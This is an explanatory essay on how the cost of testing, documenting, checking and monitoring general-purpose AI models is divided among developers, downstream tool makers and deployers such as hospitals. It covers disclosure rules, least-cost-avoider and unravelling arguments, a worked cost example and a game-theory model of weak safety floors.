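# Who Pays to Assess the Safety of AI Models: Developers, Deployers and Disclosure Rules

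## What assessing a model involves, and who can do each part

A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a system that one company trains and many other organisations use for different tasks. It is usually a large language model. The company that trains the model is its developer, though EU law calls it the model's "provider". An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital, bank or employer, is a deployer. There is often a downstream developer between the two, a company that adapts someone else's model or builds a product on it.

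Before a deployer can rely on such a product, someone has to assess the model, which means finding out how it behaves and what risks it carries. Assessment includes testing, reading documents, checking claims and monitoring, and it takes money and staff time. Developers hold most of the information about their models and decide how much to share beyond what the law requires. Some laws now require them to disclose specified information, and some also require them to run tests. These rules affect how much of the assessment deployers do themselves, how much they pay for through the product's price, and how much nobody does.

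### From the developer to the hospital

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes and sells the tool to a hospital. The model's developer decides how to train it, which general tests to run and what safeguards to add. The tool company decides how to validate the product clinically and how to catch errors. Weaknesses already in the model are hard for the tool company to find, and the developer cannot anticipate every clinical use.

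The chain from a model's developer to the organisation that uses it can include several companies. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes one such chain at the University Medical Centre Groningen, a Dutch academic hospital. OpenAI developed the model, GPT-4o, and Microsoft's cloud service ran it. Epic, which makes the hospital's electronic record software, chose the model, built the summary tool and wrote the prompt, the standing instructions for what the model should produce. The hospital's researchers could not replace or reconfigure the model, and the exact prompt is a trade secret.

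No company in such a chain knows every part of it. Developers know their models' limits and common failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers know the setting where harm would occur but are often smaller and less technically capable. This was less of a problem with older, single-task AI, because the developer knew the final use and often worked with the customer. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025).

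Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, propose a rule for dividing the work: a company should take on the tasks for which it has enough information and capability to act usefully, or much more than others in the chain. To apply the rule, it helps to split assessment into five jobs:

1. Testing the model for inherited risk, meaning risk that comes with the model itself and so reaches every product built on it.
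2. Writing up the results, usually in a model card or system card, a developer's document on a model's intended use, test results, limits and risks.
3. Checking whether the developer's claims are true and complete.
4. Context-specific testing, which means trying the model on the tasks, data and users of one particular deployment.
5. Monitoring the system in use.

### Testing for inherited risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that products in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. For example, the model behind the notes tool might sometimes repeat personal data from its training material. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses this example of a fault that the developer can detect and reduce far better than a deployer can, by changing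 the training or adding filters. If the developer does not look for it, every customer has to look separately.

The developer has the best access for this job. Some tests require the training data or the inner workings of the model, and Barrett and colleagues assign those to the developer. The tool company normally sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, so it can test the model's answers but cannot examine its inner workings. Models with openly published weights (the numbers that training produces) are an exception, since anyone with the skill can examine them. Outsiders cannot realistically repeat the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

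Third-party assessment, meaning testing or auditing by a body that is neither the developer nor the deployer, can help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes in the UK and the US have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But even with access and staff, an assessor may not be able to tell how safe a model is. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap": pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and developers cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that it will avoid a specific harm.

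### Writing up and checking the results

Only the developer knows which tests it ran, under what conditions, and which ones went badly, so the developer has to write them up, although the tool company has to write a second document about its own product. Even then, a write-up can be of little use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Nearly all had a model card and 75.2% had some safety-specific content, but safety sections often consisted of general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no test method or observed failure. A hospital cannot tell from such a warning whether the problem would affect a discharge summary. In interviews and a survey for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream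 Developer* (2025), poor documentation was one of the biggest obstacles for companies that build on other people's models.

Checking the developer's claims requires access to its internal records and independence from it, and few organisations have both. The developer's own staff have access but also have an interest in the result. The hospital is independent, but it cannot see those records and rarely employs anyone who could interpret them. Most outside assessors also rely on public information, and Brundage and colleagues observe that this seldom shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. They propose auditors with secure access to non-public material, whose conclusions many customers could share. Each hospital would then not have to attempt its own evaluation of the model, though somebody would still have to pay the auditor.

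A deployer with suitable data can check a claim about a model's performance, but that data can't settle a claim about what the developer did during training. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recounts a well-known case in which outside researchers tested the performance of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They measured how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, far below its advertised performance.

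### Testing in context and monitoring

For context-specific testing, the hospital has its own records and clinicians who understand them, which the others lack. In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried an Epic summary tool on recent patient records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed their written comments on 147 summaries in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. They counted 46 reports of missing information and five of hallucinations, or statements that the record does not support. The tool used an early version of GPT-4, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The type of error still matters, because a reader can find an omission only by comparing the summary with the patient's record, which the developer normally does not have.

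Software can do part of the comparison. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on 5,000 past hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would have included in a summary. A language model then checks whether the 100 highest-ranked sentences appear in the AI's version. The check costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, but building it took a large archive of records and a university research team. Clinicians still have to judge what it flags.

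Hospitals vary widely in how much testing they can do. According to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, knew of no American health system capable of the validation that AI needed. Duke University's health system has since put its record-search tool through a randomised trial in seven specialties, then a four-month security and governance review, as Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*. Duke also built the tool, so it had engineers and control that a hospital buying from a vendor would lack. Some hospitals do much less. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, looked at hospitals using predictive AI, an older kind of tool that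 estimates, for example, a patient's risk of readmission. About a third did not consistently test it for accuracy, test it for bias or monitor it.

Faults can also arise in the components between the model and the finished application. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current evaluations look at the model or the application and miss these components. The San Diego tool could handle only a limited amount of text, so it sometimes left out whole notes, and it used the same fixed prompt for emergency doctors and family doctors. The hospital could notice the results, but only the vendor could change the tool.

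Monitoring in use raises a similar problem, because the organisation that sees an error may be unable to fix it. Duke logs every request with the user, the patient record and the response. In Groningen, privacy settings prevented outside companies, including the cloud provider, from having people review the text going in or out. This protects patients, but it also means the developer will not learn of a bad summary unless the hospital reports it. NTIA, a US government agency, recommends in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that information flow in both directions. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that policymakers consider requiring healthcare vendors to supply monitoring mechanisms. Assessment also has to be repeated, because changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's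 findings misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

### Three ways of bearing a cost

An organisation can bear the cost of assessment by doing the work itself. At Groningen, eight clinicians compared 292 AI-written summaries with the physicians' own versions. The study had no specific grant, so the hospital presumably paid for most of their time.

A company can also pay for work that someone else does. If a developer spends more on testing, it may charge the tool company more, and the tool company may then charge the hospital more. Economists use the term "pass-through" when the company that first pays a cost shifts it to its customers or suppliers. Contract terms can also shift costs, for instance when a developer's terms require the tool company to run certain tests. The hospital can therefore end up paying part of the cost of a duty that the law puts on the developer.

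If nobody assesses a model, its errors can harm people. One summary in San Diego confused moderate with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, which could have led a physician to choose the wrong treatment. Kahl and colleagues note that the physician would be liable for acting on the error. The injury would fall on the patient, who was not a party to any contract in the chain.

### Four types of regime

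Rules differ in which of the five jobs they require and who must do them. The table shows four basic types of rule, using the notes tool as the example.

| Regime | What the developer must do | What remains for the tool company and the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Nothing by law; it chooses what to test and publish | Any job the developer leaves undone, as far as they have the access |
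| Mandated disclosure | Disclose set information | Tests the developer chose not to run, checking, context-specific testing, monitoring |
| Mandated testing with disclosure | Run set tests and disclose the results | Checking, unless a third party does it; context-specific testing; monitoring |
| Duties on deployers alone | Nothing by law | The same work as under voluntary disclosure, now with legal duties on the hospital |

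Voluntary disclosure is a light-touch regime, even when developers have signed voluntary commitments. Mandated disclosure, with or without a duty to test, is a mandated-transparency regime. Neither has to include a safety floor, which is a minimum level of safety that a rule requires companies to meet. Under a rule that requires only disclosure, a developer can publish a poor result and keep selling the model.

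The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued to NTIA that duties should fall on deployers because they decide how AI affects people. But a hospital may then have a duty to manage faults it has no means of finding. Putting duties on deployers may also affect the developer's effort. In the formal model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules on downstream companies alone can make the final product less safe. Laws often mix approaches. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties at several points in the chain.

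### Disclosure to the public, a regulator or a customer

A disclosure rule also has to specify who receives the information. Barrett and colleagues recommend telling everyone as much as is reasonable about risks, incidents and known limits, and telling downstream companies anything else they need to know. Details of security weaknesses can stay out of public documents if auditors can see them. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators, and shortened or redacted versions to everyone else. Teichmann describes separate channels in EU law for informing authorities, companies that build on a model, and the public.

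Suppose a developer's tests show that its model often loses details from the middle of very long documents. If the developer publishes the finding, the hospital can read it and concentrate its own tests on patients with long records. If the developer tells only a regulator, the hospital saves work only if the regulator issues a warning or gets the fault fixed. If the developer tells its customers, the information goes to the tool company, because the hospital buys from that company and not from the developer. The tool company might then split long records into shorter pieces before sending them to the model. It might also take no action and not tell the hospital, which would then have to discover the missing details for itself.

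## Economic arguments for and against putting the duty on developers

A rule that makes developers test their models and disclose the results moves work from many organisations to one. Whether this saves money or makes anyone safer depends on who can do the work most cheaply and on what the other organisations would have done without the rule. Most of the arguments come from older debates about accidents, company shares and consumer loans.

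### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law should therefore tend to make the party that could have prevented an accident most cheaply pay for it. Lawyers now call this party the "least-cost avoider". Suppose a $100 guard on a machine prevents the same injuries as $1,000 of training for its operator. If the manufacturer has to pay for the injuries, it has a reason to fit the guard.

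Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned the idea into a test for courts. The judge looks for the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. A developer that finds that its model repeats personal data can retrain the model or add a filter. A hospital that finds the same fault can only complain to its vendor or stop using the tool. But if the tool misreads an abbreviation that only one hospital uses when summarizing its records, that hospital is better placed to notice. The test therefore supports duties on developers for inherited risk and duties on deployers for risks that arise in their own setting.

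When nobody knows who the least-cost avoider of a harm is, Calabresi advised putting the cost on the party that can most easily pay or persuade that avoider to act. In AI this is often the developer, because it already has contracts with the companies that build on its model. Hundreds of hospitals, by contrast, would have to organise themselves before they could bargain with a developer.

Calabresi was writing about liability, which leaves each company to choose its own precautions and makes it pay if they fail. A duty to test and disclose applies before any accident, and legislators have to choose some of the precautions. Liability may already achieve part of what such a duty would. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court found a breach of the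 duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight in the US, since courts consider what is reasonable and not only what is customary. An injured patient would still need evidence of what the developer knew and did, most of which the developer holds.

### Duplicated search

The second argument for developer duties comes from securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish their accounts and main risks. John Coffee defended this requirement in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984). Information about a company is a public good, because one investor can use it without using it up and an analyst who uncovers it cannot easily stop others from benefiting. Analysts therefore do too little research of some kinds. Investors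 also waste money when many of them pay to find the same facts in the hope of trading on them first. If the company publishes those facts, investors don't each have to pay to find them.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel were more doubtful in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984). They accepted that repeated searching is wasteful, but argued that a company has its own reason to reduce it, because investors will pay more for shares that cost less to investigate. They gave more weight to the effect on outsiders. One company's figures help investors to judge its competitors, and the company cannot charge them for this. It may also hold back information that would be useful to rivals. In both cases it discloses less than would be best for investors as a whole.

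Both points also apply to AI. A hospital should be willing to pay more for a tool whose model comes with good test results, which gives the developer some reason to supply them. But published results also help rival developers, researchers and hospitals that buy other products, none of whom pay for them. Unlike investors, hospitals gain little by keeping a finding secret, so they could share the cost of one investigation without a rule requiring it. But they would need to agree on who pays, and each would be better off if the others paid.

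### Why developers might disclose without a rule

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, gave a stronger reason to expect voluntary disclosure. Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 50. The developer with 90 gains by publishing its score. The average of the remaining four is then 40, so the developer with 70 publishes as well. The average falls to 30, the developer with 50 publishes, and so on until only the worst is silent. Buyers can then work out its score too. Economists call this "unravelling".

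Unravelling requires that sellers know their own quality, that disclosure costs little, that buyers can trust what sellers publish, and that buyers infer low quality when a seller discloses nothing. None of these conditions holds reliably for AI models.

Buyers cannot tell a developer that has not run a test from one that is withholding a bad result, because both report nothing. A developer may also prefer not to know what a test would show. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, describe this incentive in the case of tests that measure whether criminals could use a model for tasks such as hacking. If a realistic test shows that they could, the developer may have no way to prevent the misuse and would have to admit that it released the model knowing this.

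Besides the expense of writing a document, disclosure carries risks, since a published weakness can help attackers, rivals and people who want to sue. Buyers rarely have the access they would need to check a developer's claims, so they usually have to take them on trust.

The simple version of the theory also assumes that quality is a single number. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* explains why a general-purpose model has no such number. An older tool that predicts readmission has one task, and an evaluator can compare its predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has no single intended task, so evaluators test broad abilities, such as reasoning, using questions that often bear little resemblance to real work. A developer can choose among hundreds of such tests and publish the flattering results, and a hospital cannot notice that a result is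 missing if it has never heard of the test.

Full voluntary disclosure also requires buyers to treat a missing test result as a bad sign. Many hospitals do not consistently test the predictive tools they already use, so they are unlikely to mark down a vendor for an absent result. Even a hospital that did would base the price it pays on its own losses, which may be smaller than the patient's. Developers are therefore likely to publish only what buyers already ask about and what makes their models look good.

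### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate how much duplicated investigation could matter. Suppose 500 deployers use products built on one model. Investigating the risk they inherit from the model costs $200,000, reading a disclosure costs $5,000 in staff time, and context-specific testing costs each deployer $50,000.

| Cost | Every deployer investigates | The developer investigates once and discloses |
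|---|---|---|
| Investigating inherited risk | 500 × $200,000 = $100 million | $200,000 |
| Reading the disclosure | None | 500 × $5,000 = $2.5 million |
| Context-specific testing | 500 × $50,000 = $25 million | $25 million |
| Total | $125 million | $27.7 million |

The rule saves $97.3 million, almost all of it because 500 organisations no longer investigate the same thing separately. They spend the same on context-specific testing with or without the rule, because no developer can do that testing for them.

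The left-hand column is unrealistic, however, because most deployers would not spend $200,000 on investigating a model. Let *p* be the share that would, *N* the number of deployers, *I* the cost of an investigation and *R* the cost of reading a disclosure. Without the rule, deployers spend *pNI* on inherited risk. With it, the developer spends *I* and the deployers spend *NR*. The rule lowers total spending only if *pNI* is greater than *I* + *NR*, which simplifies to:

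*p* > 1/*N* + *R*/*I*

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.2% plus 2.5%, or 2.7%, so the rule lowers total spending if at least 14 of the 500 deployers would have investigated and raises it otherwise.

At the extreme, if nobody would have investigated without the rule, deployers spend $25 million without it and the total with it is $27.7 million. The additional $2.7 million, or $5,400 per deployer, pays for information that nobody had before. This is worth paying if the information prevents at least $5,400 of harm per deployer on average, for instance by giving each a 1% chance of avoiding a loss of $540,000. Because the rule raises compliance costs in this case, the argument for it depends on its safety benefits.

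Most of the 2.7% threshold comes from the cost of reading the disclosure. If 20 tool companies read it and pass on what matters, so that the hospitals do not have to read it themselves, reading costs $100,000 instead of $2.5 million and the threshold falls to 0.3%. The calculation assumes that a deployer's investigation would be as good as the developer's, which overstates what deployers can do because they lack access to the training data. It also leaves out changes in behaviour, such as deployers cutting their own testing because they expect the developer to have done enough.

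### Uses that developers cannot foresee

Narayanan and Kapoor object that most questions about safety can't be answered until someone specifies a context. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email leads the reader to a fraudulent website. The email may be an ordinary request to click on a link, and the model that writes it has no access to the website. A developer could therefore prevent its model from writing phishing emails only if it blocked all emails. They would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

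This is a good argument against expecting developers to prevent every misuse, but a weaker one against a duty to test and disclose. The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It accepts that studying models makes sense when people rely too heavily on flawed medical or legal advice, which is close to the hospital's problem. It also says that developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones.

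Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Safety work on the most advanced models usually concerns dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

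Fairness is a harder case because what counts as fair differs between, say, hiring and medical diagnosis. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) conclude that regulators should not require a model to meet one fairness standard across all uses. They propose that companies supplying models disclose whom they supply and study how their development choices affect fairness, while deployers evaluate the model in context and share information about its users. Under this division, a developer can disclose useful information even when it cannot foresee a particular use.

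### Disclosures that nobody reads

The best-known critics of disclosure rules are the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) surveyed research on loans, medical consent, consumer contracts and other areas, and found that the rules generally failed to inform people or improve their decisions. They blame the method as well as its execution. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must assemble and present it, and readers must find, understand and use it. A failure at any stage can make the disclosure useless. In a 2014 post about their book on the subject, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

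A disclosure rule can do harm because a legislature that has passed one may feel that it has dealt with the problem and never pass a stricter rule. In AI, a requirement to publish test results could take the place of a minimum safety standard. Unread disclosures also cost money. In the worked example, if no deployer reads the developer's report, the $200,000 is wasted unless publication changes what the developer does.

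How far the critique applies to AI depends on who reads the disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing about rules meant to protect inexperienced people who deal with experts, such as a first-time borrower facing a lender. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of their book, repeats their count of 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. A large bank buying an AI product, by contrast, has lawyers, engineers and a procurement office, and it makes similar purchases repeatedly. A small clinic is much more like the borrower. Critics of American rules on hospital software have said that clinicians also ignored model cards.

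One expert reader can also serve many others. In Coffee's argument, not every shareholder had to study company accounts, because analysts could do so and their trades would affect the share price. Tool companies, auditors and insurers could do similar work for AI, but no share price would spread their findings, so they would have to pass them on in warnings, ratings or contract terms.

Publication may also change the developer's behaviour directly. Raman and colleagues cite audits of AI products that led companies to alter or withdraw the products after public criticism, but warn that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability. Bubb accepts much of the critique of disclosure rules but rejects a general presumption against them, and wants regulators to test which ones work. Bubb's conclusion is the better one for AI, because the readers of disclosures range from regulators to family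 doctors and a format that suits one may be useless to another.

### Disclosures that nobody can produce or check

A rule can also require information that does not exist. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether American regulators could make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work, and finds technical obstacles to all four. For instance, a law might require a model to explain each of its answers, but existing methods do not explain the most advanced systems well, and experts disagree about which methods to use. "Fairness" has several mathematical definitions, and a system often cannot satisfy all of them at once.

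The institutional obstacles may be greater. An agency can enforce a disclosure rule only if its staff know what to ask for and can tell whether the answers are true. Guha and colleagues thought that no US agency was well placed to audit AI systems, and noted that keeping private auditors independent and their audits accurate is notoriously difficult.

These problems are more serious for some disclosure rules than for others. A developer can report which tests it ran, under what conditions, and which failures it saw, even if it cannot predict how often its model will make a serious mistake in hospitals. Such a record is also easier to audit than a prediction. Guha and colleagues themselves support measures to give regulators more information about emerging risks, including reports of harmful incidents and better oversight of outside auditors.

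Distrust would reduce the savings in the worked example. If 50 of the 500 deployers did not believe the developer and investigated anyway, they would spend another $10 million. Paying an auditor $200,000 to confirm the developer's report would cost far less, provided the deployers believed the auditor.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that better documentation can both raise safety and lower costs, partly because a developer with good records faces less risk in court. They draw their evidence from nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and do not measure savings at AI companies. If good records were clearly profitable, more developers would probably publish them already.

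### Higher prices and small developers

Another objection is that developers will pass the cost on to their customers, and some probably will. A developer that recovered all $200,000 from its 500 customers would add $400 to each bill. A hospital that would otherwise have investigated for itself still saves $194,600 after paying the $400 and reading the disclosure. A hospital that would never have investigated spends $5,400 more and gets information it had not chosen to buy. Passing the cost on changes who pays for the work but not how much work is done, and the objection is strongest for deployers that get little value from the results.

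Developers may not pass the full cost of a safety investigation on to customers. That cost does not rise with each new customer, so under standard price theory a developer with market power has no immediate reason to change its price. The cost can still raise prices over time if it drives competitors out or discourages new ones.

That possibility makes the burden on small developers more serious. The same $200,000 comes to $20,000 per customer for a developer with only ten deployers. The threshold in the formula also rises from 2.7% to 12.5%, so the rule saves money only if at least two of the ten were already planning an investigation. Guha and colleagues warn that some proposals for regulating AI, even otherwise useful ones, could help powerful incumbents and reduce competition.

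Legislators can exempt small developers or require them to disclose only what they already know, which costs much less than new testing. Exemptions are risky, because a small company can release a model with serious faults that many others then adopt. The number of organisations that rely on a model would be a better basis for assigning the duty than the developer's size, at least for preventing those organisations from each searching for the same faults. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of a model's market impact.

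### Regulating models, uses or companies

The question of exemptions is part of a wider debate about what should trigger a rule. The trigger could be a feature of the model, the user's purpose, or the size of the developer.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues for regulating uses. The same model can write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable content; draft legal documents, where the worries are invented facts and leaks of confidential information; and produce computer code, where the worry is security holes. A rule for the model as a whole can't account for these differences. Regulators then rely on things they can measure, such as the amount of computing power used in training, which are poor indicators of any of these harms.

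Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that features of models make poor triggers for regulation but think that rules on uses can be just as burdensome. Such rules fall on deployers first, but higher compliance costs can discourage organisations from adopting AI, which also hurts developers.

Their main example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from new training methods and from using more computing power on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the bill's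 threshold. Computing power is also hard to count, because officials would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the generation of artificial training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They expect this would cover five to ten firms in the US, and small developers would be exempt automatically. The law could also address matters that no test of a single model would reveal, such as how a company guards its secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff.

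The proposal to regulate AI by company was designed for the new and severe risks of the most advanced systems, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and is not presented as the only way to regulate AI. It fits a hospital's needs less well, because a developer with a modest budget could supply a model used by thousands of clinics and still not be covered. A company-based rule could require the largest developers to investigate inherited risk, but rules on particular uses would still have to cover context-specific testing and popular models from smaller firms.

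### Duties on downstream developers

None of these triggers settles how to treat downstream developers, which can change a model after its original developer has tested it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain that these developers can increase risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, sometimes by accident. For example, a company might train a model further on medical notes, after which it answers dangerous requests it used to refuse. The original developer's test results would then no longer describe the product that a hospital buys.

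The least-cost argument supports a duty on the company that made the change, since only it knows exactly what it did. Williams and colleagues give the example of requiring it to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents. But downstream developers are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations, so a duty on all of them would be hard to enforce and expensive for the small ones. Many also lack the information about the underlying model needed to test it well.

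Governments could instead require the original developer to guard against risky modifications, for example by limiting what customers may change. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and those companies usually have the money and expertise to comply. But it also gives them a reason to forbid harmless changes, such as adapting a model for a hospital, and the regulator cannot intervene directly if the safeguards fail. A third option is to pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law, which costs least but may leave serious risks unaddressed.

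Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now. They also recommend that any law regulating the original developers include some duties concerning modifications. They would add direct duties only for downstream developers that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. A company that writes a prompt for summarising discharge notes would probably have no duties under such a rule. A company that retrained a powerful model and removed its safeguards might have to test it again before release.

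## A formal model of how rules shift safety spending

A safety rule for one company in a chain can change what the others spend, because the companies respond to one another. The cost comparison with 500 deployers left out this effect. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari study it in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. They find that a weak minimum safety standard for downstream companies alone can make a product less safe than having no rule. Well-chosen minimum standards for both the developer and the downstream company can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits.

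The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026. Laufer's summary of the published version, in Fast Company Middle East, gives the same two findings as the June 2025 text, which contains the formulas and theorems.

### Two companies and one product

The basic game has two players, a developer and a downstream company that sells a product in one market. In the hospital example, the downstream company makes the notes tool. The hospital is only a source of revenue, which rises with the product's performance and safety.

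The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the downstream company, both or neither.
2. The developer invests in performance and safety, or walks away.
3. The downstream company sees the result and adds to it, or walks away.
4. The product earns revenue, and the two companies share it in a fixed proportion.

If either company walks away, both earn nothing. The paper compares the developer's investment to a base camp from which the downstream company climbs further.

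The mechanism is easiest to follow in a simpler version, in which the companies choose only safety. Let *d* be the safety level that the developer reaches and *s* the level of the finished product. The product earns *rs*, where *r* is what the market pays for each unit of safety. The developer receives a share *δ* of this, and the downstream company receives the rest. Their profits are:

Developer: *δrs* − *c*₀*d*²

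Downstream company: (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *d*)²

The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so a company that adds twice as much safety pays four times as much. A safety floor is a minimum value for *d*, *s* or both.

### Four rules compared

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and that the companies split revenue equally. The solution starts with the last move, which the downstream company makes. That company earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, and its profit is highest when it adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. The developer anticipates this and expects a final level of *d* + 0.25, so it chooses *d* = 0.25, which maximises (*d* + 0.25)/2 − *d*². The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5, and each company spends 0.25², or 0.0625.

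| Rule | Final safety | Developer spends | Downstream company spends | Developer's profit | Downstream company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the downstream company alone | 0.49 | 0 | 0.2401 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.5 for the developer alone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream company | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

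The results for no rule and for two floors come from the paper. The middle two rows are new calculations using its formulas, with revenue still split equally.

A floor of 0.49 for the downstream company looks harmless, since the product would have reached 0.5 anyway. It changes the outcome in the following steps:

1. If the developer keeps its level at 0.25, the downstream company adds 0.25 as before. The product reaches 0.5, and the developer earns 0.1875.
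2. If the developer invests nothing, the downstream company would like to stop at 0.25, but the rule obliges it to reach 0.49.
3. Reaching 0.49 from zero costs the downstream company 0.49², or 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a profit of 0.0049. This is better than the zero it would get by walking away, so it complies.
4. The developer also receives 0.245, and it has spent nothing. This is more than the 0.1875 it would earn by investing.
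5. A small investment by the developer would not help it either. Unless it goes above 0.24, the product still ends at 0.49, and the developer has paid for work that the downstream company would have done.

The developer therefore cuts its safety level by 0.25, while the downstream company raises its own by only 0.24. Total safety falls slightly, but total safety spending nearly doubles, from 0.125 to 0.2401, because one company now does all the safety work and its costs rise steeply as it does more.

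Lower floors can reduce safety by more. The same steps show that the developer withdraws whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 leaves the product at 0.38, about a quarter less safe than with no rule. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, and a floor of 0.5 or above cannot reduce safety, because the product must then be at least as safe as it would be without the rule.

### Why the developer withdraws

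Without a rule, a developer that invests less in safety ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A minimum safety standard for the downstream company removes most of this penalty, because that company has to make up the difference. Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, gives third-party audits as an example of what a developer might cut. The game does not include audits, however, and the finding is narrower than Yildirim's headline. "Weak" here means a floor at or below the safety level that the companies would reach without it. A weak floor for the developer alone never backfires. A regulator would also have difficulty telling whether a planned floor was weak, since it would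 need to know how safe products would be without the rule.

A strict floor for the downstream company alone raises safety, but at a high cost. In the example, a floor of 1 forces the developer to contribute a little, because otherwise the downstream company would lose money and withdraw. The developer spends about 0.09, and the downstream company spends 0.5, all of its revenue. Two floors of 0.5 and 1 produce the same level of safety for a total of 0.5 instead of about 0.59.

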